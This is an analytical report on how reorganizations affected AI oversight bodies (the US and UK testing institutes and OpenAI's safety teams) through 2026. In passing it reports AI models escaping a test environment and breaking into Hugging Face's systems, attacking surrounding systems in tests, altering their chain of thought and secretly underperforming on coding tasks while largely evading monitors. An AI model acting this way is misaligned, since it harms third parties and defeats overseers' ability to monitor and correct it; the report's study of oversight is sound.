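The table gives the most plausible effect of each structure and the changes that make it hard to isolate. The times run from the reorganization to the first evidence that could support a reasonably fair judgement.

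| Body | Likely effect of the structure | What else changed | Time to a fair judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US offshore regulator | Little from separating revenue; perhaps some benefit from separating leasing | Safety rules, data, industry training, political attention | About 10 years for management; still none for the risk of a blowout |
| FEMA | The merger weakened preparedness; the 2006 reform repaired part of it | Leaders, vacancies, powers to act early, the size of each disaster | 2 years for the merger; 6 to 11 for the reform |
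| Japan's nuclear regulator | Greater willingness to refuse companies | Tougher standards, powers over old plants, specialist staff | About 8 years |
| UK financial regulators | Clearer focus on banks' soundness; uncertain benefit for consumers | Capital rules, more intensive supervision, managers' accountability | Nearly 8 years for consumer protection; still unclear for soundness |

Separation helped most clearly in Japan, where the people responsible for safety worked for an organization whose goals conflicted with theirs. At MMS, the accountants in Colorado had little to do with decisions about a rig in the Gulf, so moving them to another agency could not remove much pressure. To predict whether a separation will help, an evaluator can ask who could overrule or discourage the safety staff, and whether the reorganization removes that power. If the pressure comes from Congress or a president,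 as Carrigan argues it did at MMS, a new agency may face just as much of it.

A merger is most dangerous when the larger organization has a more urgent priority and can take the smaller one's staff or money to address it. FEMA had this problem after 2003. The Coast Guard's experience suggests that legally protecting the smaller body's functions helps, and doing so is much easier than splitting up a department later.

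FEMA's merger was judged quickly because a severe hurricane tested the agency within three years. The new structure for regulating offshore drilling had no comparable test. How soon anyone can judge a safety body therefore depends partly on chance, unless someone tests it deliberately.

### What carries over to AI

Like AI testing bodies, offshore regulators depend on industry for knowledge. When oil companies moved into deep water in the 1990s, neither they nor MMS knew how to work there safely, and MMS joined 16 of them in a project to develop the technology. This can be sensible when a technology is new, but it makes cooperation harder to distinguish from weak oversight.

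The conflict between promotion and safety also exists in AI. A government department may want its country's AI companies to grow while it houses the people who test their models. Inside a company, the conflict can resemble Japan's more than MMS's, because the executives who want to release a model may also control the safety team's budget and careers. Moving that team to another department would not remove the conflict if the same executives still made the final decision.

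The differences between these regulators and AI oversight bodies mostly make AI reorganizations harder to judge. BSEE and its sister bureau performed more than 12,000 inspections a year before their merger, according to the Interior Department, while an AI testing institute may examine a few dozen models. Oil platforms and reactors also change slowly enough for an evaluator to compare one decade with the next. AI models change within months, so if a verdict takes eight or ten years, the body could be testing entirely different systems when it arrives.

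All four government bodies also had outsiders with the authority to investigate them. GAO followed BSEE for years and reported when BSEE failed to keep its promises. A company's safety team has no permanent outside auditor of this kind unless the company or the law provides one.

Finally, most AI oversight bodies have been reorganized without a disaster first. Comparisons of before and after are therefore less distorted by starting in an unusually bad year, but no public inquiry has established what was wrong. Many AI reorganizations also bring no new powers. Japan's authority could keep a reactor closed, whereas a testing institute that depends on voluntary agreements can't keep a model off the market, whichever department it belongs to. Moving such an institute will therefore probably achieve less than Japan's reform did, unless the move also changes what it can require of developers.

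## The US and UK government AI testing institutes, 2023 to 2026

The American and British governments announced their AI testing institutes within weeks of each other in late 2023, and both have since reorganized them. The US centre is harder to judge because, in less than 18 months, its name changed twice, it received a new mandate and its reporting line changed informally, while the government's AI policy also changed. It can now test more companies' models than in 2024, but it has less control over its findings, and outsiders can't tell whether it catches more dangerous flaws.

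### The record since 2023

| Date | US centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department announces an AI Safety Institute | The AI Safety Institute opens |
| February 2025 | | It becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | It becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | |
| September 2025 | | A former intelligence official becomes interim director |
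| April 2026 | The White House removes a new director after four days; two White House officials start helping to manage the centre | |
| May 2026 | Three more companies sign testing agreements, making five | |
| June 2026 | An executive order gives other agencies a classified testing role; officials halt public reports | |
| July 2026 | The next director leaves | Its parent department merges with another |
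| August 2026 | The White House finalizes a testing framework but doesn't publish it | |
| September 2026 | It becomes CAISSI, with "super intelligence" in its name | |
| October and November 2026 | News outlets report that officials will move to, or informally answer to, the White House | |

Several of these events, such as the executive order and the directors' departures, were not reorganizations, but they could have affected the same measures.

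When Britain's technology secretary announced the institute's new name in February 2025, he said its work would not change. Ten days later, he described several changes in a letter to a parliamentary committee (Kyle, 2025). He had created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. He also wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though this may only have confirmed existing practice. The institute's mandate changed modestly along with its name, and an evaluator who relied on the minister's first statement would have missed the new team.

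The American change of June 2025 had a vaguer aim. The Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page links to a statement calling the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", a description nobody can test. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, with spreading AI through the US economy first and secure deployment fourth. The order doesn't show how staff spend their time, but the list shows that the centre had to promote American AI as well as test it, which is a milder version of the conflict inside Japan's old nuclear regulator.

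Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that the centre's change of name to CAISSI in September 2026 was part of a government-wide change of wording. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), also took the new term. The centre's mission stayed the same, so if its work improves in 2027, the new name is unlikely to be the reason.

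### Access to models

Under its original name, the US institute worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover models before and after release, allow tests in classified environments, and let specialists from other agencies take part. By then, the renamed centre had finished at least 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

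The institutes seem to have kept this access through the upheavals that followed. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of a Chinese model that the two institutes ran in July. They compared its results with those of leading American models that had their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do.

The centre's agreements with five companies don't show what share of major models it tests. Meta was not among the five in May, and no log of the tests is public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website in May without explanation. Two people familiar with the centre's role told Transformer that testing continued, so the removal isn't evidence that the agreements ended.

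The June 2025 mandate may have helped to secure the new agreements. NIST said that it and the companies had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the centre's new directives, which is the kind of evidence that links a reorganization to a result. But on 7 April, four weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a new level of hacking ability, which gave both developers and the government another reason to cooperate. Knowing when each company began negotiating would help to separate the two explanations, because if talks were already well advanced in March, they didn't begin in response to Mythos.

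The 2025 change may also have kept the institute open, though this benefit is harder to measure. The Trump administration had rejected much of its predecessor's AI policy and could have closed a body with "safety" in its title. If the new name and mandate prevented closure, the reorganization should be compared with having no institute at all, and it deserves credit for nearly all the access the centre has had since. Nobody outside the administration knows how likely closure was.

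### What the centre publishes

In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre was to continue its internal evaluations.

Some work continued despite the pause. NIST lists three assessments of Chinese models since then, covering GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The centre also co-wrote guidance on AI incidents in October. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft advice about measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves people's ability to do a task.

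In the year before the pause, NIST published at least three assessments of Chinese models, two on DeepSeek's models and one titled *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. It then published three in less than six months. Counting reports would therefore give the strange result that the centre's publication rate appears to have doubled after officials told it to stop publishing.

NIST's list shows no full report on an American model since the pause, but it shows none for the year before the pause either. The most recent seems to be a joint test with the British institute, from when the US body was still called the AI Safety Institute. Reports since then have used American models mostly as a comparison for Chinese ones. The pause may therefore have taken away little that the public had been getting. Its larger effect was to establish that officials could stop a report from being published, just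 before a summer in which the government restricted two American models and outsiders had good reason to want one of these reports.

The reports on Chinese models may also cover less than they used to. NIST (2025) found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that monitors the party, wrote to the commerce secretary in August 2026 about reports that the centre had dropped such results from its latest assessments. Under the administration's AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to publish them "as appropriate", and NIST still includes foreign influence in the centre's mission. Outsiders can't tell whether the centre stopped testing for propaganda or only stopped publishing the results, so this task belongs under "unknown" in the before-and-after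 record.

The reported reason for the pause has become less convincing over time. The order called for a voluntary testing framework, which the White House finalized in August, but the Associated Press found in November that the centre's safety reports had not resumed. Carrying out the order may involve other steps, but the administration hasn't said when the pause will end.

Some findings about dangerous models should stay secret, but the British institute published useful results about Mythos that spring without giving away instructions. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and took over an entire simulated company network in three of ten attempts. In June, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the US centre publish its research "to the extent possible".

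### Who controls the findings

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he became the centre's director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and elsewhere cites reports that the White House ousted him. The head of NIST then became acting director as well. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, 16 weeks after Fall left, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

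Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the commerce secretary also invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre around April. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Gizmodo reported that Cairncross was among the officials who ordered the pause in public reports. The White House was therefore controlling what the centre published four months before the news that it planned to move some of the staff.

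An evaluator who dated the change of reporting line to October would place the pause before the change and find that White House management made no difference to publication. Dating the change to April correctly places the pause after it. The May agreements then also come after the change, so supporters of White House involvement could claim them as a benefit.

The record shows that the centre can't publish a report if its superiors object, and that its director can lose the job within a week. But there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

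Congress provides some outside scrutiny. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six AI governance arrangements on accountability, among other qualities. Its definition of accountability requires that outsiders can see what a body does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. Members of both parties have asked the administration to explain or reverse the pause, but they can't compel an answer by letter. With fewer public reports, Congress also has less to ask about.

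### From detection to correction

No public figures show what share of real problems the US centre finds. Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US centre. A year earlier, OpenAI credited the US centre with finding two flaws in one of OpenAI's products. The contrast is worth investigating, but two documents are a small sample. Companies also decide whom to credit, and findings from classified tests would not appear in them.

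Published totals don't help either, because one model can go through many evaluations, and a quick run of automated questions may count the same as a month of expert attacks. Dividing the US centre's 40 evaluations by its $10 million annual budget, and the British institute's 22 tested models by roughly $80 million, would make the US centre look about 15 times as productive.

The two institutes already test some of the same models, so they could estimate their detection rates from the overlap in their findings with little extra work. The teams would only have to work separately for the first week of a joint test. The Kimi K3 assessment gives only combined results, so readers cannot calculate detection rates from it.

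The US government acted much more forcefully in 2026. On 12 June the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter called the order the first known case of the government telling a leading AI company to shut off its models.

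It is much less clear that the centre's findings caused this. Transformer reports that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and that his office seems to have tested it days before the shutdown, but that the centre had little influence on the decision. The tests came early enough to have mattered, so the causal claim passes a hoop test. A smoking gun would be a dated message in which an official cited the centre's results as the reason for the order, but no such message is public. The government as a whole therefore acted more, but it is not known whether it acted on the centre's findings.

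Anthropic could offer the models again from 1 July. It is also unknown whether anyone fixed a flaw, because a restriction can be lifted without a fix.

### Britain as a comparator

The UK's AI Security Institute is the obvious comparison for the US centre because it does similar work, started at almost the same time and faces the same increasingly capable models. If the danger of those models had forced governments to stop publishing, the British institute should have stopped too. It reported on an American model in the spring and published test results for two Chinese models with downloadable weights in July. But the US centre also kept reporting on Chinese models, so the July results don't show a difference between the two bodies. A better test would be whether the British institute publishes a full evaluation of an American model released after June 2026.

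The comparison is imperfect partly because Britain also reorganized. It renamed its institute in February 2025, only four months before the US renamed its own, which leaves about five quarters when neither government had reorganized its institute. In July 2026, a month after the pause in American reports, the British institute's parent department went through a merger. If the British institute slows down in late 2026, subtracting the British change from the American change will make the US centre look better than it should.

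The difference in funding is a bigger problem. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the US centre received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, which is a slight cut after inflation. The centre also has a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Transformer counts half of the loan toward this year's funding, for a total of about $15 million, and puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that. The Associated Press's figure of about eight times compares only the regular budgets. Both ratios imply that Britain spends $80 million to $90 million a year on its institute.

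Testing also gets more expensive as models improve, because the tests have to be longer and harder. An institute with more than three times the staff can meet this expense more easily, so the US centre would probably have fallen behind the UK institute even if neither had been reorganized. This violates the parallel-trends assumption, and a simple comparison would attribute to the reorganizations some of the effect of the US centre's small budget.

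The two institutes share research and run joint tests, so if political pressure slowed the US centre, it could delay some British results. The US order to Anthropic also covered foreign nationals, which would include most British testers, so the British institute may have lost access to two of the most important models of the year.

### Other possible causes

AI capabilities grew quickly even between the spring and July. In the spring, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack. By July, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best completed the whole attack in seven of ten attempts, up from three. More capable models give testers more to find and officials more reason to keep results secret. They may also have prompted the White House to take a closer interest in the centre. If so, the growth in capabilities that an evaluator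 wants to control for also helped cause the reorganization.

The executive order of 2 June is a plausible cause of nearly everything that happened to the centre afterwards. According to Budd's letter, the order told the Treasury and two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Companies may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its wider release, but an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The centre could therefore have lost influence and the freedom to publish even if its reporting line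 had stayed the same.

The order could also improve the government's access to models without improving the centre's. If developers give a model to the NSA and the centre sees it a week later, the number of models the government tests will rise while the centre has less time to work on them. The evaluator therefore needs separate figures for each agency.

The export-control action makes access after 12 June harder to interpret. A developer that saw the government shut down a competitor's models may cooperate out of fear, whatever it thinks of the centre. That fear can't explain the May 2026 agreements, which came before both the executive order and the action against Anthropic.

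In October, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the coordination across government. If agencies work together better in 2027, a before-and-after comparison couldn't show whether the improvement came from Clayton's appointment, the new force or the transfer of the centre's officials.

### Two explanations of the White House move

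The case for moving the officials is that the centre's findings were not reaching the people who make decisions. The events of June support this argument, because the government took its strongest action yet against an AI company with little involvement from its main testing unit. Kratsios, one of the centre's new managers, also wants to strengthen it, and told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". The bill discussed at the hearing would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

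The joint guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October shows that the agencies could already cooperate under the old arrangement, so it does not strengthen the case for the move. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. It came out only days after the news of the planned move, so the agencies must have done most of the work before then.

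The opposing explanation is that the White House wants control over what the centre finds or publishes. Supporters can point to Burns's removal and Cairncross's part in the pause. The choice of Anthropic for the export order may have been political, but it could also have been made because Anthropic had a model that was unusually good at hacking.

The British institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still publishes, so an institute can be close to political leaders without being silenced. The American officials' place in government therefore matters less than whether a political appointee can edit or block their findings.

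The table gives evidence that would help to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | If the aim is coordination | If the aim is control | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from a signed report to a decision | Fewer for all findings | Fewer mainly for welcome findings | No |
| Changes to ratings after testers sign them | Rare, with technical reasons | More often softer, with weak reasons | No |
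| Ratings of equally capable models | Similar for all companies | Harsher for companies out of favour | No |
| The written order to pause reports | Sets an end date or a security test | Gives political appointees open-ended approval | No |
| Full reports on American models | Resume, including unwelcome ones | Stay paused, or only welcome ones appear | Yes, if they resume |
| The testing framework | Protects the testers' wording | Lets political staff change it | No |

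The framework would be the most useful of these, because it should show who receives the results, who can change them and which models it covers. The administration has not published it. According to The Information, the letter refusing to release key documents about it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. Cairncross also helps to manage the centre and helped to halt its reports. There may be good security reasons for each decision, but with the same official involved in all of them, nobody independent can confirm those reasons. The White House could remove the technical thresholds and still publish the parts about who handles the findings.

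Checking whether full reports on American models reappear is the only test in the table that outsiders can run themselves. Suppose someone gives each explanation a 50% chance, and thinks the reports have a 50% chance of reappearing by the end of 2027 if the aim is mostly coordination and a 10% chance if it is mostly control. If the reports reappear by then, the probability of the coordination explanation rises to about 83%. If they don't, it falls only to about 36%, because officials who care about coordination may also prefer secrecy.

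### A verdict for each measure

The British institute added research on crime when it was renamed in 2025, and the change had no clear effect on its publishing. Outsiders do not know how much access it had, what it detected or how much it influenced developers, either before or after the change. The merger of July 2026 is too recent to judge.

The US verdicts below compare December 2026 with the months before June 2025. They don't support a claim that reorganizing the centre improved oversight overall. Testers can't find flaws in a model they never see, so more access could eventually outweigh the losses, but only if the centre detects those flaws and someone acts on them. It is not known whether either will happen.

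| Measure | US verdict | Confidence | Part played by reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: companies with agreements | Better, from two to five | High | The 2025 mandate may have helped; so may Mythos |
| Access: share of major models tested | Unknown | – | – |
| Detection: share of flaws found | Unknown | – | – |
| Judgement: accuracy of ratings | Unknown | – | – |
| Action: decisions based on the centre's findings | Unknown, though the government acted more forcefully | – | Probably small |
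| Correction: flaws fixed | Unknown | – | – |
| Independence: control over publication | Worse | High | Large, through White House management |
| Independence: findings altered | Unknown | – | – |
| Transparency: reports on American models | Worse than in 2024; no clear change since mid-2025 | Medium | Unclear |
| Transparency: reports on Chinese models | More reports, apparently on fewer subjects | Medium | Unclear |
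| Leadership: stability | Worse | High | Small; the cause was mostly decisions about individuals |
| Budget: regular funding | Unchanged at $10 million | High | None |

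## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI doesn't publish its safety teams' budgets, staff lists or minutes, so anyone judging their reorganization has to rely on company posts, news reports and system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI releases with its models. These sources show that important parts of the company's oversight still worked after July 2026. OpenAI gave a model its highest danger rating, slowed the model's development and published unwelcome findings about it. The sources don't show whether the reorganization made oversight better or worse.

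### Four teams in three years

| Team | Job | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, from July 2023 | Research on controlling AI much more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 as both of its leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 as its leader, Miles Brundage, left, and other teams absorbed it |
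| Mission Alignment, from September 2024 | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission, that AGI should benefit everyone | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its staff to other teams |
| Preparedness, from October 2023 | Assessing catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Disputed |

The end of Superalignment matters more for oversight than the end of Mission Alignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that Mission Alignment had seven employees and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote the mission, not to test models, so its closure is weak evidence about oversight. Superalignment was a research team, but someone could have checked whether OpenAI kept its promise to give the team, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured when it made the promise. The team lasted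 ten months, and its co-leader Jan Leike wrote as he left that it had struggled to get computing power.

In May 2026, during Elon Musk's court battle with OpenAI, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, described the remaining teams. According to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, he listed Preparedness as a separate team and said that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. This description doesn't show which tasks had ended, so any task not known to have continued belongs under "unknown" in the before-and-after record.

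The merger came two months later. Stan reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. OpenAI had now placed its safety organization under a research leader twice in less than two years. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the safety teams were separate and independent throughout the period before July 2026.

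### What the two sides agree on

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the Financial Times report by saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team, which Engadget understood to be the only change.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Separate leaders cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, and all report to Jain | Agreed; OpenAI said so itself |
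| Scandinaro no longer heads Preparedness | Reported by Engadget; OpenAI's statement doesn't contradict it |
| The Preparedness team still exists | Disputed |
| OpenAI was streamlining before selling shares to the public | Reported as the company's own description; its denial doesn't address this |
| People lost their jobs | Unclear; Engadget mentions staff cuts, while The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job |
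| Someone has replaced Scandinaro | Unknown |

Part of the dispute is about what counts as a team. In April 2025, when an earlier head of Preparedness stepped down, a spokesperson had already described the work as spread across several teams. A year later, Kolter called it a team. If the same people do the same work under new leaders, OpenAI could sincerely say that the team still exists, and the Financial Times could reasonably say that it was disbanded.

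A more useful question is who does the team's work now. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made the team responsible for researching, evaluating, monitoring and forecasting risks, and for combining the results in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff. The team also had to maintain the framework and recommend changes to it. The new leaders can evaluate risks within their own subjects, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly who forecasts risks across all the subjects or writes the combined reports. Jain may do this herself, though as head of safety she has many other duties.

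### Two explanations and their predictions

Supporters of integration can argue that safety staff have more influence when they work beside the people who plan training runs. They hear about a new ability early, while the model is still easy to change. And when one executive is responsible for both research and safety, nobody can dismiss a safety problem as another department's concern.

Sceptics can answer that this executive also has to deliver new models, so a cyber risk specialist who reports up that line may hesitate to recommend delaying one. A separate team has less to lose by objecting, and its head can take the objection to the company's leadership. If OpenAI splits the team by subject, there may be no one who both understands all the risks and has the standing to say no.

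Preparedness never had a veto. OpenAI explains in its summary of the 2025 framework that the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Only the board's committee can stop a release that management wants. The Preparedness team's influence came from writing the assessments and arguing for them. Dispersing the team could weaken that influence, but the sceptics' case is weaker if it assumes that the team also lost a veto.

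The two explanations lead to different expectations for five measures.

| Measure | If integration helps | If dispersal hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Testing starts during training, so testers get more days before a decision | Launch dates squeeze testing, especially tests that span several subjects |
| Release delays | More pauses early in development and fewer just before launch | Delays happen mainly when a written rule or a public incident forces them |
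| Objections upheld | Fewer formal objections, because staff settle problems early; costly ones still succeed | Fewer objections, because staff expect to lose; costly ones fail |
| Departures | A rise for a few months, then a return to normal | Specialists keep leaving and generalists take their posts |
| Published risk assessments | At least as much detail, including bad news | Good coverage of single subjects, but little on combined risks and softer wording of bad news |

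Both explanations predict fewer objections, so counting them would not help. An evaluator needs to know what happened to the expensive ones.

### The August halt

OpenAI has confirmed in its own posts that it halted some work in August 2026, though press accounts often treat several steps as one. The halt came after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly.

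OpenAI announced a separate pause in some Astra work on 7 August over a possible Critical rating. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and says it restarted that run on 28 August.

The rule behind the Astra pause is older than the merger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The pause therefore shows that OpenAI followed an existing rule under its new structure, but it doesn't show that the new structure made the company more cautious.

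Under the earlier arrangement, OpenAI had also prepared for its models to reach a new danger level. When they approached the High level for biology in June 2025, it announced stronger safeguards, wider testing and more work with outside experts.

Fortune (2026) called the August halt the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. No earlier model had reached the Critical level, so OpenAI never faced the same decision under the old structure, and the pause alone doesn't show that oversight improved.

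The Hugging Face incident makes the halt even harder to interpret. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after the incident to harden its systems. Both statements could be true if the incident added urgency to work already under way. But any management would have been under pressure to stop and check after its models had broken into another company.

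Suppose someone gives each explanation a 50% chance. If integration helps, they think OpenAI would have halted work in these circumstances with a probability of 95%. If dispersal hurts, they still put it at 80%, because of the written rule and the recent incident. After the halt, their probability that integration helps should be:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

That is barely a change. Carrying on without a pause would have been much stronger evidence against the new structure, lowering the probability to 20%, since 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2. OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence for integration than the halt, because outsiders know of no new emergency that forced it.

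The incident also happened weeks before the reported disbanding, so the disbanding can't have caused it. Fewer serious incidents in 2027 would not prove that the new structure is safer, because OpenAI reorganized around the time of an unusually bad event and hardened its systems soon afterwards.

### System cards before and after

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, a day before the news of the merger, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) eight weeks later. Comparing the length of the two cards is a poor way to measure the merger's effect on oversight, because the models pose different levels of risk. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity and Astra as Critical, and a more dangerous model should come with a fuller assessment however the safety teams are organized.

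The figures for automated attacks on the models' safeguards are an even worse basis for comparison. OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, and 200,000 for Astra. The apparent fall of about 70% could mislead an evaluator, because the Astra figure covers only one measured portion of the work and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also reports that its attack methods have become more efficient, so an hour of testing may now find more.

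How OpenAI reported bad results is more informative. The Astra card warns that the model has become harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions to alter its chain of thought in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model of the previous family. In another test, researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on coding tasks and hide it. The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring caught only 2.1% of these cases. The company concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model secretly underperforming.

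OpenAI would probably have left these results out if it had been hiding its worst ones. They also matter for more than one kind of risk, since a model that underperforms on purpose could make every other danger rating too low. OpenAI points this out in the card, so someone at the company was still thinking about how risks combine. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a fuller account of the limits of its alignment tests, including that finding no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

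The cybersecurity rating is also hard to square with a weakened safety staff. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's own experts did get working attacks on a browser and an operating system. When they realized that the first browser attack had worked on a version without all the usual protections, they made Astra try again on the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Managers looking for a reason to choose a lower rating could have cited Irregular's result. They chose Critical anyway. (A sceptic might reply that the rating also advertises how capable the model is, and that OpenAI released it within four weeks.)

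Some of the card's favorable results should be read with more caution, including Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in refusing forbidden cyber requests. According to the card, the prompts came from programs instructed to defeat OpenAI's models, and OpenAI expected its older models to do badly on them. The gap therefore probably exaggerates the improvement, although half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra.

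In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which concern the earliest stages of training. Much of that work must have begun before July, so the new structure deserves little credit for what looks like a successful correction.

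It is also unclear from the cards whether testing time rose or fell. Britain's AI Security Institute ran four tests of how easily people could monitor Astra, but reported that limited time had restricted the depth of its work. It couldn't complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent. That counts slightly against the new structure, especially since OpenAI had delayed the release. But neither card gives the number of days testers had, and the institute has also had less than a week with another developer's model.

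OpenAI restricted outside evaluators before the merger as well. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June with unusually good access, including a version without safeguards and the model's full chain of thought, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. If a later METR review were milder, anyone evaluating the merger would first need to check whether the approval rules had changed.

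Release dates are also hard to compare. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview in June under a U.S. government access process that OpenAI says should not become the long-term default. That process therefore caused part of the wait for the model.

### Departures, rules and the board

Safety staff were leaving OpenAI long before 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety there and only about 16 remained. His figures cover the months around the end of Superalignment. They are one former employee's estimate, but they suggest that losing several specialists in a year would not be unusual for the company.

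The 16 can't serve as a baseline for the 200 safety staff in the May 2026 report, because the 200 include people who work on everyday guardrails and investigations. Comparing the two numbers would suggest a twelvefold expansion that probably never happened.

The departures of summer 2026 don't yet fit one explanation better than the other. Heidecke left, as did Chloé Bakalar, the company's ethics lead. CTech also lists departing executives from outside safety, such as Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer. A general shake-up before the share sale could explain all the exits. To test the sceptics' prediction, an evaluator would need to know how many biology or cybersecurity specialists leave by mid-2027, and who replaces them.

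OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, more than a year before the merger, which suggests that a separate team does not guarantee strict rules. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revision, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, it had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Safety experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised the company for publishing it.

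On 18 August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework again, to cover training as well as release. The new version will be a useful test because outsiders can compare its wording with the old version line by line. They should check whether the exception for rivals remains and whether anyone below the chief executive gains the power to stop a training run. Published scores of company frameworks would not reflect a change in who does the work if the text stayed the same.

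Outsiders know very little about what the board's safety committee did. OpenAI doesn't mention it in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. According to the Astra card, OpenAI's leadership decided to release the model after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, so the advisory group survived the reorganization. The card doesn't show whether the group recommended the release date that management wanted, or whether the board's committee considered using its authority to delay.

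### Testing compared with restructuring

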